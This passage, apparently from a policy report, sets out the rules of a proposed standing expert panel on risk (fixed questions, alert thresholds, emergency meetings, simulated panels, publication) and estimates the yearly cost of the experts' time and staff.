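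| Questions | Ten questions with fixed wording; any new version runs beside the old one for a round |
| Schedule | A short round in three quarters of the year and a full round with discussion in the fourth |
| Combining answers | Equal weight for each field; staff measure change only among returning members |
| Thresholds | An average above a level set in advance, or a rise of more than two standard errors among returning members |
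| Emergency meeting | Within seven days of a listed event, a near miss or a request from any five members |
| Evidence | All members who vote on an alert can read the documents behind it, under a duty of secrecy |
| Simulated panels | Monthly, on two stored models; they can bring a human round forward but never cancel one |
| Response | Within 14 days, the official acts, orders an investigation or closes the alert, and gives written reasons |
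| Publication | All estimates, every alert and every response, with secret details removed |

The experts' time would be fairly cheap. LEAP's early surveys took experts a median of 44 minutes, and the long economic survey by Karger and colleagues took eight hours. If each short round takes one hour, the full round eight, and each of two emergency meetings two, each expert would work 15 hours a year and the whole panel 450. At the $100 an hour that Karger and colleagues paid, this would cost $45,000. Lorenz and Fritz note that some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour, and at $400 the cost would be $180,000.

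This budget covers only answering existing questions. It excludes building a new risk model, which took the ransomware experts up to a month of part-time work per scenario, and it excludes permanent staff. Two or three people would have to prepare the evidence, run the simulated panels, check the thresholds and follow up on late replies, and their salaries would probably exceed the experts' fees.
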